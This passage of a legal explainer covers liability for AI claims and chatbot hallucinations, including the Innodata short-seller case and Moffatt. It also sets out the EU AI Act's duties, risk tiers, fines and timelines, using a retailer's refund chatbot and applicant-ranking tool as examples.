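Companies can also get into trouble over what they say about their AI. The version of *When AI Gets It Wrong* published by the law firm Barclay Damon says the US Federal Trade Commission expects businesses to substantiate AI-generated claims like any others. Investors may sue as well. According to Fortune (2026), a short seller, who profits when a share price falls, accused the data company Innodata in 2024 of exaggerating its use of AI. A class action and a 30% fall in its shares followed. The accusation doesn't prove that Innodata misled anyone, but it is a warning to the chief executives Vashishta describes, who have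 promised more AI than they have delivered.

Kevin Szczepanski, who wrote the article, argues that the legal risk comes from failing to govern and verify hallucinations, not from the fact that they occur. His view fits *Moffatt*, where the tribunal considered the care the airline had taken. This approach favors companies that keep records of their tests and corrections, but careful checking won't excuse every breach, such as withholding a refund that a statute guarantees.

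### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act adds duties that apply before anyone suffers a loss. It can cover companies outside the EU if people in the EU use their systems or the output, according to *The Impact of the EU AI Act* (Vranesevic Grbic, 2026). A *provider* develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A *deployer* uses a system in its work. A retailer that buys a refund chatbot is normally a deployer, but one that builds its own is also the provider. A buyer of a high-risk system can also take on the provider's duties by putting its own name on the system or substantially changing it.

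The Act sorts systems by risk. An ordinary refund chatbot falls into the limited-risk tier, where the main duty is to make sure customers know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. This duty doesn't require the answers to be correct, so a company could meet it even if its chatbot told customers about a 90-day returns policy that doesn't exist.

A tool that filters or ranks job applicants is high-risk because recruitment is on the Act's list of sensitive uses. The Act exempts some listed systems that don't materially influence a decision, but not those that profile people, as ranking tools generally do. The retailer's two systems are therefore subject to very different duties.

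| | Refund chatbot | Tool that ranks job applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's main duties | Ensure customers know they are dealing with AI | Manage risks, test, document, control data quality, enable logs and human oversight, register the system |
| Deployer's main duties | Give staff suitable AI training | Follow the instructions, assign trained human oversight, monitor, keep logs, inform workers and applicants |
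| Original start date for the main duties | August 2, 2026 for disclosure | August 2, 2026 |
| Maximum fine for most breaches | €15 million or 3% of global turnover | €15 million or 3% of global turnover |

For large companies, the maximum fine is the higher of the two amounts. The better-known maximum of €35 million or 7% applies to banned practices, such as AI that manipulates people in ways that cause significant harm. Those bans took effect on February 2, 2025, as did the original duty on staff training. They might cover a chatbot designed to exploit vulnerable customers and talk them out of large sums, but are very unlikely to cover one that gives a wrong refund date.

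The start date for high-risk duties may differ from the original timetable. Tech Jacks Solutions' *AI Paradox Weekly #7* (2025) reported that the European Commission had proposed, in its Digital Omnibus package, delaying them until late 2027 or 2028, with the earlier date for listed uses such as hiring. A company buying a hiring tool should check the date in the current text of the Act before signing a contract.

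Even during a delay, the retailer would have to follow European discrimination and data protection laws, which already apply to hiring whether a person or a machine ranks the applicants. It would still need to find out why the tool marked down those 300 people, and its contract with the vendor should give it access to the records it needs.
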